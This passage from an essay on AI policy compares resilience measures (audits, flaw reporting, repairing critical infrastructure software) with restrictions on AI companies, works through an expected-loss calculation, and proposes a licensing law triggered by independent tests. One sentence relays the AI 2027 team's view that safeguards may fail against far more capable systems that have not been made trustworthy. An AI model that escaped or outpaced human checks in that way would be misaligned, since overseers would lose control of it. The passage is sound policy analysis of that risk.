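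Both sides of the joint essay support audits, protection for whistleblowers, government expertise and limits on AI control of critical systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for repairs and screening in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They want experts to use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want people who report flaws to be rewarded. They think restricting access to dangerous models would gain only a few months, because openly available models catch up quickly.

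A few months could still help large companies, though not most hospitals, repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many organisations, which makes it much harder than issuing an order that restricts a few AI companies.

Preparation can also cost too much. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate AI, even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. The C/L rule does not support this in general. For example, a programme might have a 5% chance of working and, if it works, cut the risk of a $10 trillion loss by 1 percentage point. That would lower the expected loss by $5 billion, so the programme would be worth funding at $1 billion but not at $100 billion.

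Resilience has a further limit if AI advances very rapidly. The *AI 2027* team expects other safeguards to fail against systems far more capable than people unless developers have made those systems trustworthy. Burdensome restrictions might then be justified, though they would do more harm than good if AI stagnated. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether they will have evidence in time to change course. Legislators could act on that advice by passing a licensing law that takes effect only when a model exceeds set limits in independent tests. The law would impose little burden if AI stagnated, but it would work only if the testers could examine models before companies began using them internally.
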